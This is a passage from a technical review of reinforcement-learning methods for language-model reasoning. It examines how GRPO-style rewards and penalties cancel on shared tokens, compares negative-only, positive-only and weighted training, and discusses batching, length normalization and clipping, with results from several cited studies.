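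When Cheng and colleagues left tokens out of an update, the results supported this account. Leaving out tokens that were both uncertain and identical to a given token made the given token less likely in 75% of cases, compared with 50% when random tokens were left out. When the omitted tokens met only one of the two conditions, the figures were 66% and 43%. Leaving out more of the strongly linked tokens made the effect larger. The test shows that updating on one copy of a token changes the probability of other copies, which cancellation requires, but it doesn't measure how completely the rewards and penalties offset each other.

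From these results Cheng and colleagues propose the cancellation hypothesis. Material that appears equally in successful and failed responses receives opposing pushes that offset each other, while material more common in successes keeps a net reward. They express it for any feature of a response, such as a word or a type of step:

net push on the feature = sum over responses of (advantage × amount of the feature in the response)

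The advantages in a group add up to zero, so a feature present in equal amounts in every response gets no net push. A response either contains a prefix or lacks it, so for a prefix the amount is 1 or 0, and the formula again gives n(q−p), apart from the division by the standard deviation.

Word counts show roughly how the cancellation works. In a group with four successes and four failures, each success has a weight of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. If the word "so" occurs ten times in the successes and ten times in the failures, its net push is zero. If "check" occurs six times in the successes and once in the failures, its net push is 3 − 0.5, or +2.5. This calculation treats every occurrence as equally strong, but in a real model the strength varies with the surrounding text, so a penalty on a word in one context may only partly offset a reward for it in another.

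In *SALT*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about whole gradients and regard it as a problem. They split each response's gradient into the group's average and a remainder. Because the advantages sum to zero, the average cancels and the model learns only from the remainders. As they increased the group size from 2 to 256, the amount of independent information in the update leveled off, so much of the extra sampling was wasted.

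Their remedy, also called SALT, reweights responses to reduce the cancellation. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on MATH, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.1% with SALT, compared with 29.3% with GRPO. But SALT also discards the negative weights in one part of the update, so weaker penalties could explain some of the gain. When every response shares a sound step, the cancellation prevents failures from weakening it, but also prevents successes from strengthening it.

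### Which tokens gain

Cancellation would be of little use if it removed sound steps from the update but left noise, so Cheng and colleagues tested whether the tokens that gain probability are the ones that help.

In one test, Cheng and colleagues updated the same model in two ways from a fixed batch of responses, once using only the successes and once using all of them. Updating on the successes alone mostly reinforced formatting and stock phrases, which appear in nearly every response. Updating on all the responses shifted the gains toward nouns, verbs and conjunctions. The researchers interpret this as a shift from templates to reasoning. But parts of speech are a crude guide to reasoning, and the result can't distinguish a sound step from an unsound one.

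Their other test measured the value of individual tokens directly. They picked equal numbers of tokens that GRPO had made more likely and less likely, from both successful and failed responses. For each token, they sampled 256 continuations that began with it and 256 that started just before it, where the model could choose any token. The difference in success rates, adjusted for how often the model would have chosen the token anyway, estimates how much better the token is than its alternatives.

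Tokens that had gained probability had higher values on average than tokens that had lost it, in both failed and successful responses. This is the most direct evidence that GRPO can separate better steps from worse ones within a failed response. The difference was clearest when Cheng and colleagues looked at the least predictable 40% of tokens, and it shrank when they included more predictable ones. Repeating the update on the same batch widened the difference.

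The difference is also very small. Cheng and colleagues chart it in thousandths, on a scale where a difference of 1 is the gap between certain failure and certain success. A small average is expected, because most single tokens have little effect on the final answer. But at a success rate near 50%, the estimate for one token has a standard error of about 0.04 even after 512 continuations. The finding holds only for averages over many tokens, so many valuable tokens in failed responses could still lose probability.

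### Two readings of one formula

Deng and colleagues use the same formula to argue against blanket penalties. Both groups find that penalties on failed responses reduce the gains of similar successful ones, but they disagree about whether the model needed those gains.

Deng and colleagues count it as a loss when a correct response gains less likelihood under GRPO than under an update that uses only successes. Cheng and colleagues see much of that difference as useful filtering. If successful and failed responses both contain the phrase "To determine", an update on successes alone makes the phrase more likely. This raises the log-probability of the correct responses but doesn't help the model reach the right answer. Under GRPO, the penalty on the phrase in failed responses cancels that gain. If cancellation is working properly, the likelihood of correct responses should therefore rise unusually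 little.

The group of eight shows how a fall in a correct response's likelihood can be consistent with cancellation. The successful response that checks primes one at a time has a net weight of −0.5 on the start of its check, because two failures share that start, while its later tokens have a weight of +0.5. If the model was unsure about starting the check and nearly certain of everything after that, the loss can exceed the gain, making the correct response less likely. This drop is harmful if the check is a good method that failed twice by bad luck, but helpful if the check leads to fewer right answers.

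A correct response's likelihood changes by the same amount in both cases, so that change can't distinguish them. The estimates of token value come closer to doing so, but Cheng and colleagues sampled tokens without recording whether the surrounding reasoning was sound. Deng and colleagues didn't estimate the value of the tokens whose penalties most held down the likelihood of correct responses.

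## The case for penalizing failed responses as a whole

Training that never rewards a success comes closer to settling whether blanket penalties do harm than measuring changes in the likelihood of correct responses. Zhu and colleagues trained models only on the models' own failed responses, with a weight of −1 on every token. A correct list of primes in a failed response then takes the full penalty, and no successful response offsets it. Because there is no group baseline, even questions that the model always fails add such penalties.

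Models trained this way got better, and on most measures they came close to models trained with GRPO. If those penalties seriously damaged sound reasoning, the models should have gotten worse.

### Training on failures alone

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight responses to each problem. They compared negative-only training with PPO, GRPO and positive-only training, which gives every token of a successful response +1 and ignores failures. They tested each model with 256 responses per question. The table gives the percentage of questions solved. The last row shows a variant that gives successes a small weight.

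| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
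| Weighted variant | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

With one attempt per question, negative-only training raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO. With 256 attempts, it matched the original model, while every other method did worse than the original. Positive-only training did worst, leaving 8.8% of the questions unsolved after 256 attempts, compared with 3.1% for the original model. The original model overtook positive-only training with as few as four attempts.

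The two smaller tests add less evidence than the table suggests because they have so few questions. AIME 2025 has 30, and the scores with 256 attempts correspond to 16 solved by negative-only training, 15 by GRPO, 14 by the original model and 13 by positive-only training. On AMC23, which has 40, negative-only training and GRPO differ by one question. Positive-only training also had the best single-attempt score on both tests.

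The comparison with GRPO is imperfect. Zhu and colleagues gave GRPO and PPO a small extra penalty for drifting from the original model, but left it out of positive-only and negative-only training because both worked better without it. These two methods share the same settings, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

The other model in the study was Qwen3-4B, which can answer either directly or, in thinking mode, after long reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking mode off. Negative-only training brought its single-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, compared with 93.9% for GRPO and 94.5% for the original model with thinking mode on. Positive-only training did not improve the model, and it significantly lowered pass@k on MATH and AMC23. Qwen3-4B could already solve these problems in thinking mode, so the result shows penalties bringing out an existing ability rather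 than teaching the model new mathematics.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Low entropy means the model writes nearly the same thing every time. Entropy fell quickly under positive-only training and stayed close to the original level under negative-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. This fits the scores, because a model that keeps varying its approach benefits more from 256 attempts than one that repeats itself.

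### Why sound steps can survive

Baselines explain part of the result. Negative-only training is equivalent to using a baseline of 1, and positive-only training to using a baseline of 0. A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, so with unlimited fresh samples, and ignoring response length, both methods would move the model in the same direction.

Yet the two methods' models scored 5.7 points apart on MATH with 256 attempts. The gap must come from factors the average leaves out, such as small samples, repeated updates on the same batch and division by response length. Negative-only training is therefore a severe test of whether noisy penalties gradually make sound steps less likely, but a weak test of whether the average penalty pushes the model in the wrong direction.

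Sampling luck alone can make positive-only and negative-only training produce different results. Suppose a model knows two ways to solve a problem, both of which always work, and uses each half the time. In eight attempts, it happens to use the first way five times and the second three times. Positive-only training then makes the first way more likely, so the model will probably use it more often in the next batch too, and a few rounds of this can eliminate the second. Negative-only training makes no update because nothing failed. If both ways sometimes fail, the one the model used more often will usually receive more penalties, which pushes the balance back toward even.

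Zhu and colleagues offer two explanations of their own for the survival of good reasoning.

The model's confidence is the main protection for sound early steps. A penalty pushes down a token's score in the final layer in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the push is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 but only 0.01 at 0.99. Once a response has listed 2, 3, 5 and 7, the model is nearly certain to write 11 next, and penalizing the 11 has almost no effect. The same is true of grammar, copied numbers and routine arithmetic, which make up much of a typical solution.

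The penalty for a failed response is weak on tokens the model was confident in, but nearly full strength on rare ones. Zhu and colleagues based their argument on a simplified loss in which the push on a token with probability p is p(1−p), which is small for both very likely and very unlikely tokens. The loss they trained with uses the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and at the first update on a batch its push is 1−p. The two formulas agree for confident tokens, but at a probability of 0.01 the simplified loss gives a push of about 0.01 and the real one gives 0.99. A good idea that the model tries once in a hundred attempts therefore receives nearly the whole penalty when the attempt fails. Clipping, which in their training takes effect after a token's probability falls by 20%, limits the damage from any one batch.

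Their other explanation is that negative-only training stops updating the model on a question once the model answers it correctly every time, while positive-only training keeps reinforcing answers the model has already mastered. This is an advantage over positive-only training but not over GRPO, which also makes no update when all eight responses are correct.

A drawback of this rule is that questions the model can't solve never drop out. A question with no successes adds eight penalized responses each time it comes up, compared with one for a question with seven successes. As the model improves, the questions it can't solve make up a growing share of the training signal. Their final answers give no information about which steps were better, since every step led to failure. On average, the penalties on such a question cancel, because penalizing every option equally doesn't change the model.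 In a single batch, however, they make the model less likely to repeat whatever it happened to write.

### Where confidence offers no protection

After listing the primes in response to the question about odd primes, the model must choose how to continue. Suppose it starts a list of odd numbers with a probability of 0.5 and starts checking the primes one at a time with a probability of 0.4. Penalizing these choices gives pushes of 0.5 and 0.6, compared with about 0.01 in the middle of a list. Both choices are sound, but the model isn't confident enough in either to keep the push small.

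Cheng and colleagues found that copies of a token affect each other most where the model is unsure of them, so the indirect effects are largest in the same places. A penalty on the first words of a method therefore also affects other responses that use the method, including successful ones, and negative-only training provides no rewards to offset it.

At such a branch, a sound step is protected only by its success rate. If listing the odd numbers fails more often than checking one by one because the model makes slips later on, listing loses probability, however good the method is. The confidence argument therefore explains well why negative-only training leaves a model's basic competence intact, but it is a poor account of what happens to the model's choice of approach.

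In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) doubled the penalty on the 20% of tokens in failed responses that the model had been most confident in, then phased out the extra penalty over 200 training steps. With this change, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 50.8% on three mathematics tests, compared with 48.3% without it. Many of those tokens must have belonged to sound steps, so the result counts against the view that penalizing sound steps does serious harm. The result is also hard to explain under the confidence argument, because even a doubled penalty on a nearly certain token should have very little effect.

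### A small weight for successes

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably when they continued negative-only training for hundreds of updates, and they concluded that some reinforcement of successes may be necessary. They instead propose Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives each token of a successful response +0.1 and each token of a failed one −1.

This variant matched PPO's 76.6% on MATH with one attempt and had the best or tied-for-best score for every number of attempts up to 64. On AIME 2025 it solved 17 of the 30 questions within 256 attempts, one more than negative-only training. It also avoided the decline in longer runs.

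Weighting successes by +0.1 and failures by −1 is equivalent to changing the baseline. Subtracting a baseline of 10/11 from a reward of 1 or 0, then multiplying by 1.1, gives exactly these weights. GRPO sets its baseline at the model's success rate on each question, while the weighted variant uses about 0.91 for all of them. On a question that the model solves a quarter of the time, GRPO without its division by the standard deviation would give successes +0.75 and failures −0.25. The weighted variant gives them +0.1 and −1, so almost all of the training signal comes from the failures.

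Tang and colleagues tested the variant on three models and five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and programming. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0 | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

The variant beat the stronger of its two rivals every time, by 0.8 to 1.2 points. These margins are only slightly larger than the reported measurement errors of 0.5 to 0.8 points. Tang and colleagues tested each model every five training steps and reported the version with the highest average on the same five benchmarks. This selection inflates all the scores somewhat and would hide any decline late in training.

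They also looked for the best balance by multiplying the weights of successes or failures in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training by factors from 0.2 to 5. The ratio between the two weights mattered much more than their size. Heavier weights on successes raised the training reward faster but made responses shorter and less varied, and heavier weights on failures did the opposite. Weighting successes half as much as failures gave the best results on held-out questions. Zhu and colleagues used a ratio of one tenth, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one multiplies raw rewards and the other multiplies advantages. Both results support weighting failures more heavily than the usual algorithm does, and neither supports removing the rewards for successes.

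### Other models and longer runs

Tang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with only one kind of response. They trained each of the three models for 300 steps on DAPO-Math, a set of competition problems. The results depended heavily on the starting model.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues had used, improved under either method, though less than when trained on both kinds of response. With 32 attempts per question, negative-only training did about as well as full training but no better.

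DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's solutions, got worse under both methods. Its performance on new questions declined less when it trained on failures than when it trained on successes, even though training on failures led to lower reward on the training questions.

Qwen3-8B-Base did worst. Training only on successes taught it to guess the answer without working it out, and its reward fell sharply before recovering. It made no steady progress when trained only on failures, and eventually produced garbled text. Tang and colleagues attribute this to repeated penalties, which kept moving probability away from the tokens the model favored until irrelevant ones became likely. This is a more basic failure than the loss of a few sound steps, and it shows that the protection for confident tokens can fail in a long training run.

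Part of the instability may come from the software. Training systems generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on failures widened this difference, and that heavier penalties widened it further. Some of the damage from long negative-only runs could therefore come from this numerical mismatch, and better software might reduce it.

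Training only on successes is no safer for a model that has already been trained extensively. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each of 2,069 questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 7.5 points. Every method they tried that also used the failed responses did better. Performance also fell, though much less, when Deng and colleagues dropped GRPO's penalties.

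### Harder tasks

Negative-only training makes bad responses less likely while preserving good ones, so the model must already be able to produce good responses. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mirage or Method?* on tasks that their models could barely do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on either mathematics or SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of computer-generated logic puzzle. Full training used DAPO, and the one-sided versions left out either the successes or the failures.

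| Model and test | Before training | Negative-only | Positive-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

Training only on failed responses improved both models at mathematics nearly as much as full training did. It produced no improvement on the logic puzzles, where training only on successful responses produced more than half of the full gain.

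A model that solves 1% of its puzzles can fail in many ways. Each failure rules out one of them and gives almost no information about what to do instead, whereas a single success shows a complete solution. GRPO also gives a rare success more weight than each failure. When one response in eight is right, its formula gives that response +2.65 and each failure −0.38. Wu, Wang and colleagues otherwise kept DAPO's settings, which include a group baseline, so their penalties on hard questions were probably milder than Zhu and colleagues' flat −1.

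Negative-only training slowed the fall in entropy on the puzzles too, but accuracy was still poor. Higher entropy keeps the model's attempts varied, which helps only if some of them are good.

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works where a model is already strong, as measured by pass@k before training. Zhu and colleagues similarly limit their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family. But Llama, which Wu, Wang and colleagues class as weak at mathematics, gained slightly more from training on failures than on successes on MATH500. It solved about a third of those questions before training, so a moderate success rate may be enough.

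Another doubt is that some of Qwen's strength in mathematics may be memory. When Wu, Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of a MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for Llama. Penalties could make such a model look better by making it more likely to give answers it had already seen. But memory can't be the whole explanation. Negative-only training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-attempt score from 6.1% to 10.0% on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. Llama also improved from 60.4% to 67.2% on a set of puzzles where the researchers found no sign of memorization.

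Outside mathematics and logic, *EAPO* (2026) compares positive-only and negative-only training of Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions, which have no single right answer. On one test set, a language-model judge gave responses an average score of 0.783 after positive-only training and 0.544 after negative-only training. Two automatic measures of similarity to reference answers were higher after negative-only training, at 0.194 compared with 0.147 and 0.792 compared with 0.688. On another test set, the judge's scores were much closer, at 0.738 after positive-only training and 0.702 after negative-only training. Penalties kept the responses varied but did less to make them precise. This is a bigger drawback for open-ended questions than in mathematics, where ruling out wrong answers brings a model closer to the right one.

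### Learning from failures as good examples

Another kind of experiment trains a model to imitate failed responses. Yang and colleagues collected 19,000 responses with wrong final answers and 19,000 with right answers to the same questions from a public dataset of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on each set, raising the probability of every token, including mistakes.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
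|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| Fine-tuned on right answers | 52.75 | 39.42 |
| Fine-tuned on wrong answers | 41.67 | 34.00 |

Fine-tuning on the wrong answers improved the model about three quarters as much as fine-tuning on the right ones. The proportion is approximate because Yang and colleagues describe fine-tuning the base model but compare the result with the instruction-tuned version. They attribute the gain from wrong answers to useful behavior within the failed responses, such as checking a result, correcting an error or trying another approach.

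This supports the critics' premise that failed responses contain a lot worth keeping. It doesn't show whether the sound steps or the style caused the improvement, since a model could improve just by learning to write long solutions and check them. It also seems to contradict the results of Zhu and colleagues, whose models improved by becoming less likely to produce failed responses.

The difference comes from which model wrote the failures. DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger than Qwen2.5-14B, and even its failed attempts contain better steps than the smaller model would usually write, so the smaller model improves by copying them. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, each model trained on its own failures, which are on average worse than its other attempts at the same question. A training update depends on how a step compares with what the model would otherwise do, so a strong model with a better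 alternative can be right to avoid a correct step that a weak model should copy.

If this is right, copying failures should help less once a model has become good at the task. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this in one of its baselines, which fine-tuned two Qwen models and one Llama model on failed reasoning after they had already gone through reinforcement learning. The extra fine-tuning did not consistently beat reinforcement learning alone.

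### Penalizing near misses

Responses that go wrong only at the end may be the most useful failures to learn from, even though blanket penalties should do the most harm there because these responses contain the most sound steps. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that plausible wrong answers were far more effective as negative examples than other wrong answers. Models trained on them became much better at telling correct answers from plausible mistakes. An obviously bad answer adds little, because the model is already unlikely to give it.

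Di and colleagues trained a separate model to produce wrong answers with convincing reasoning. They paired each of these with a correct response from the model they wanted to improve, then used DPO to make the correct response more likely relative to the wrong one, without exempting sound steps in the wrong one. Of their methods for using failures, only this one beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over seven benchmarks by about two points.

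So penalizing a whole response can help even when much of its reasoning looks right. But in the experiments on near misses, each penalized response was accompanied by a correct one, and rewards for the correct response could offset penalties on the reasoning they shared. Negative-only training has no such rewards, and the experiments did not test whether it could work without them.

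## Does cancellation survive real training conditions?

Rewards for successful responses exactly cancel the penalties on failed ones only if the responses open with the same tokens, carry matching weights and enter the same update. Even then, a good step gains probability only if the group contains enough responses to show that the step is good. Real training does not fully meet any of these conditions, though some matter much more than others.

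### How much text responses share

To see how often responses overlap, Sullivan and Koller trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics questions, once with six responses to each question and once with 36. All but 12 of the 6,700 groups of six had at least one shared prefix, as did all 1,100 groups of 36.

That can make overlap seem nearly universal, because a group counts even if only two of its responses share just their first token. A better measure is the share of a response's tokens that are in a prefix it shares with at least one other response. In both runs, this share rose sharply during training while accuracy on held-out questions leveled off.

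Exact cancellation covers little of a long response at first and more later on, because training makes models more predictable. Suppose that two responses that have matched so far choose the same next token 95% of the time. On average, they will share 0.95/0.05, or 19, tokens before they diverge, which is about 2% of a 1,000-token response. If they choose the same token 99% of the time, they will share 99 tokens, or about 10%.

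Even the better measure overstates the protection for sound steps, because it includes prefixes that appear only in failed responses. If two failed responses share an opening that no successful response contains, every token in that opening receives the full penalty twice. The figures also come from one small model sampled at a temperature of 0.75, which makes its choices more predictable than they would be at the temperature of 1.0 that Cheng and colleagues used.

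### Small groups often misjudge a prefix

A shared prefix gains probability when the responses that contain it succeed more often than the group as a whole. In a group of eight, that comparison uses very few responses.

Suppose three of the eight responses open with a prefix that leads to the right answer 60% of the time, and the other five take approaches that work 40% of the time. The better prefix loses probability whenever its three responses have a lower success rate than the other five. For example, there is a 29% chance that exactly one of the three succeeds. In that case, the prefix loses probability if at least two of the other five succeed, which happens 66% of the time. Across all cases, the update lowers the better prefix's probability in 29% of groups.

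The table keeps the same success rates and proportions but increases the size of the group.

| Responses in the group | Responses with the better prefix | Chance that the better prefix loses probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 28.8% |
| 16 | 6 | 18.8% |
| 32 | 12 | 12.3% |
| 64 | 24 | 5.5% |

A 20-percentage-point gap between two approaches is large. With success rates of 55% and 45%, training on even a group of 64 responses would make the better prefix less likely about one time in five.

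Sullivan and Koller give an example with partial scores. Three of six responses share an opening and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The responses with the shared opening average 0.33 and the whole group averages 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely, even though it led to the only perfect score. Three outcomes are too few to tell whether that is a mistake. If the true success rate is 60%, an estimate from three responses has a standard error of 0.28, larger than the gap between most pairs of steps.

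Repetition helps because the errors go in both directions. In the group of eight, the better prefix has an average net weight of +0.375 (without dividing by the standard deviation), with a typical deviation of 0.67. Four groups of eight would provide about as much evidence as one group of 32 if the model stayed the same, but it changes between groups. A prefix that loses probability by bad luck will appear in fewer responses next time, which leaves fewer chances to correct the error.

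### When the responses differ in length

The original GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DaGRPO*, write out what this does to a token that a right and a wrong response share:

net weight ∝ (advantage of right response / its length) + (advantage of wrong response / its length)

Suppose the advantages are +A and −A, the right response has 200 tokens, and the wrong one has 800. Each token in their shared prefix gets A/200 − A/800, or +0.00375A. That is three quarters of what the right response alone would contribute, even though the prefix appears once in a success and once in a failure. If the lengths are swapped, the same token gets −0.00375A. The sign depends on which response is longer, regardless of the quality of the prefix.

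In practice the error more often favors shared openings, because wrong responses tend to be longer. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) found this in both models it trained, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B. The division therefore usually protects the beginning of a long failed response, whether or not that beginning is sound. It also works against careful methods that take many tokens when they succeed and only a few when they fail.

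Dividing every token by the same number removes the problem. *DAPO* uses the total length of all the responses, so in the example the shared token gets A/1000 − A/1000, which is zero. However, this gives long responses more total weight, as *HISPO* (2026) points out. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as a tradeoff, with less bias but noisier updates.

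A common divisor restores cancellation on shared openings but can unbalance the rewards and penalties on later tokens. In the example, each of the right response's 200 tokens gets a reward, and each of the wrong response's 800 tokens gets a penalty of the same size. If both responses use the word "so" once every 50 tokens, the word gets four rewards and 16 penalties. This does no harm over unlimited samples, because the alternatives to "so" at those points get similar penalties, but a single update contains far more penalties than rewards. Huang and colleagues show that the balance between rewards and penalties depends on the average length of right and wrong responses.

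Their remedy averages separately over the tokens of correct and wrong responses, then weights each average by the number of responses in that group. They compared the three rules on two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses to each question. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks at the end of training.

| Model and training set | Division by each response's length | Common divisor | Separate averages |
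|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Of these rules, only the common divisor makes a shared opening cancel exactly, but it had the worst final result in three of the four comparisons. At its peak, it beat division by each response's length in three of the four, but it then declined more as training continued. Separate averages had the best final result in three comparisons, although they weight shared openings unevenly. With one response of 200 tokens and one of 800, the weights are again A/200 and −A/800.

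Exact cancellation on shared openings seems to matter less than keeping the total rewards and penalties in balance. The differences are mostly one to three points, and the best rule varies with the model. Huang and colleagues attribute this variation to response lengths. In their account, equal weighting of responses does worse on Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its response lengths varied more, and the common divisor does worse on Qwen3-1.7B because its right and wrong responses differed more in length.

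### When updates split a question's responses

GRPO's weights add up to zero across all the responses to a question, but training software often divides those responses among several updates. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, each sampling round produced 1,024 responses, eight to each of 128 questions, and the software split them into four mini-batches of 256, with one update each. By default, the software assigns responses to mini-batches by length, to keep the processors equally busy, regardless of which question they answer.

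Suppose four of a question's eight responses are right and four wrong, and two of the eight land in the first mini-batch. There is a 43% chance that both are right or both are wrong. If both are right, an opening that all eight share gets a reward with no penalty to offset it. Later mini-batches contain an equal surplus of penalties, but by then the model has changed, and its gradients with it. The optimizer also rescales each update, so the later penalties don't exactly undo the earlier reward.

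Cheng and colleagues tested the extreme case by putting all the responses with positive advantages in some mini-batches and all those with negative advantages in others, so that no update could offset one with the other. Training performance dropped substantially. However, the models that Zhu and colleagues trained only on failures improved, so a model can learn without cancellation. Large updates in alternating directions may harm training more than steady updates in one direction.

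They then tried the opposite by changing the usual procedure in two ways. The first change keeps all the responses to a question in the same mini-batch. The second collects responses until there are enough positive and negative advantages to make up a batch. Two of the models required an even split, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base required at least a quarter of each. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

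| Model | Usual batching | Questions kept together | Signs balanced | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Keeping each question's responses in the same update is the cleaner test, because it changes only which responses enter an update together. It raised the average by 4.5, 1.8 and 1.1 points, which is good evidence that the timing of rewards and penalties matters and that ordinary training loses some of the cancellation the theory predicts.

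Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed under the usual batching, so much of its 7.2-point gain comes from avoiding that collapse. For the two models that trained more stably, the combined gain was 4.2 points for the smaller and 1.7 for the larger, and both did slightly worse on AIME 2025.

Besides changing cancellation, balancing the signs discards some responses, requires extra sampling to replace them, and leaves fewer batches with almost nothing to learn from. *DAPO*'s filter, which removes groups of responses that are all right or all wrong, has a similar benefit, but Cheng and colleagues turned it off to save computing power. Some of the gain from balancing might therefore disappear against a baseline that uses the filter.

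A separate measurement supports the idea that the mix of signs matters. Cheng and colleagues found that tokens gaining probability were slightly more valuable on average than tokens losing it. When they varied the mix, this difference shrank or reversed in batches where nearly all responses were right or nearly all were wrong, so cancellation is weakest when a model can barely do a task or has almost mastered it. The difference grew when they raised the batch size from 16 to 96 or the number of responses per question from one to eight, especially among the most valuable quarter of tokens.

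### Clipping and an unstable opening tag

Clipping can take effect starting with the second update on a batch. With common settings, it removes the reward on a token once the token's probability has risen 20% above its level at sampling (28% in *DAPO*), and removes the penalty once the probability has fallen 20% below that level.

Within those clipping limits, rewards and penalties on a shared prefix still cancel, because the probability of each copy of a token has changed by the same proportion. Outside them, clipping removes either the rewards or the penalties, which tends to return shared tokens' probabilities to where they started. If other updates raise a shared token's probability from 0.50 to 0.65, clipping removes its rewards, and the remaining penalties push the probability back down. If they lower it to 0.38, clipping removes the penalties instead, and the rewards push it back up.

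For tokens that the model is confident about, clipping can only remove penalties. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so it never reaches the 20% limit where clipping would remove its reward, but clipping does remove its penalty once its probability falls below 0.72. This gives routine sound steps a little extra protection. A token with a probability of 0.01 has much less room to move, since clipping removes its reward above 0.012 and its penalty below 0.008.

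Wu and colleagues trained search agents that had to begin every stretch of reasoning with a fixed tag. Every response contained the tag, so its rewards and penalties should have cancelled, but it didn't settle. The tag's two main pieces were clipped 5,486 and 5,433 times, compared with 102 times for the bracket that closes it and 40 or fewer for any other token.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals from successful and failed responses, which made the tag's probability fluctuate. Conflict alone can't fully explain it, since equal and opposite signals would cancel within an update. A likely reason they don't cancel is that the tag appears again after each search. If a failed response contains four searches and a successful one contains one, the tag occurs five times in the failure and twice in the success, so it receives a net penalty even if the two responses have equal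 and opposite weights. The later tags also follow different documents, so only the first can cancel exactly.

The fix was to write the tag into the agent's input, so that the model no longer produced it and training no longer updated the model on it. For Qwen2.5-7B, this alone raised the average word-overlap score against the known answers from 49.15 to 52.63 across seven question-answering benchmarks. It also let training run to the end. Ordinary GRPO had collapsed at step 58 of 205, after which the model's output became garbled and then repeated fragments such as pieces of the tag.

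The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the change, because the score for ordinary GRPO comes from a version saved before the collapse, after much less training. Removing the tag also didn't cure the instability completely, since 7.4% of the outputs were still close to nonsense. But the experiment shows that when cancellation fails on a few tokens that carry no reasoning, it can damage a whole training run. This harm differs from the loss of sound steps, and scoring the mathematics or the searches more accurately wouldn't by itself prevent it.

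### When too much cancels

When all the responses to a question are nearly the same, cancellation is almost complete and leaves little to learn from. Chang and colleagues measured cancellation by dividing the squared length of the combined update by the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. For eight responses of equal weight, this ratio is 8 if they all push the model in the same direction, 1 if they push in unrelated directions, and 0 if they cancel completely. The ratio was low under ordinary GRPO and *DAPO*, and it fell further as groups grew, although larger groups also covered a wider range of directions.

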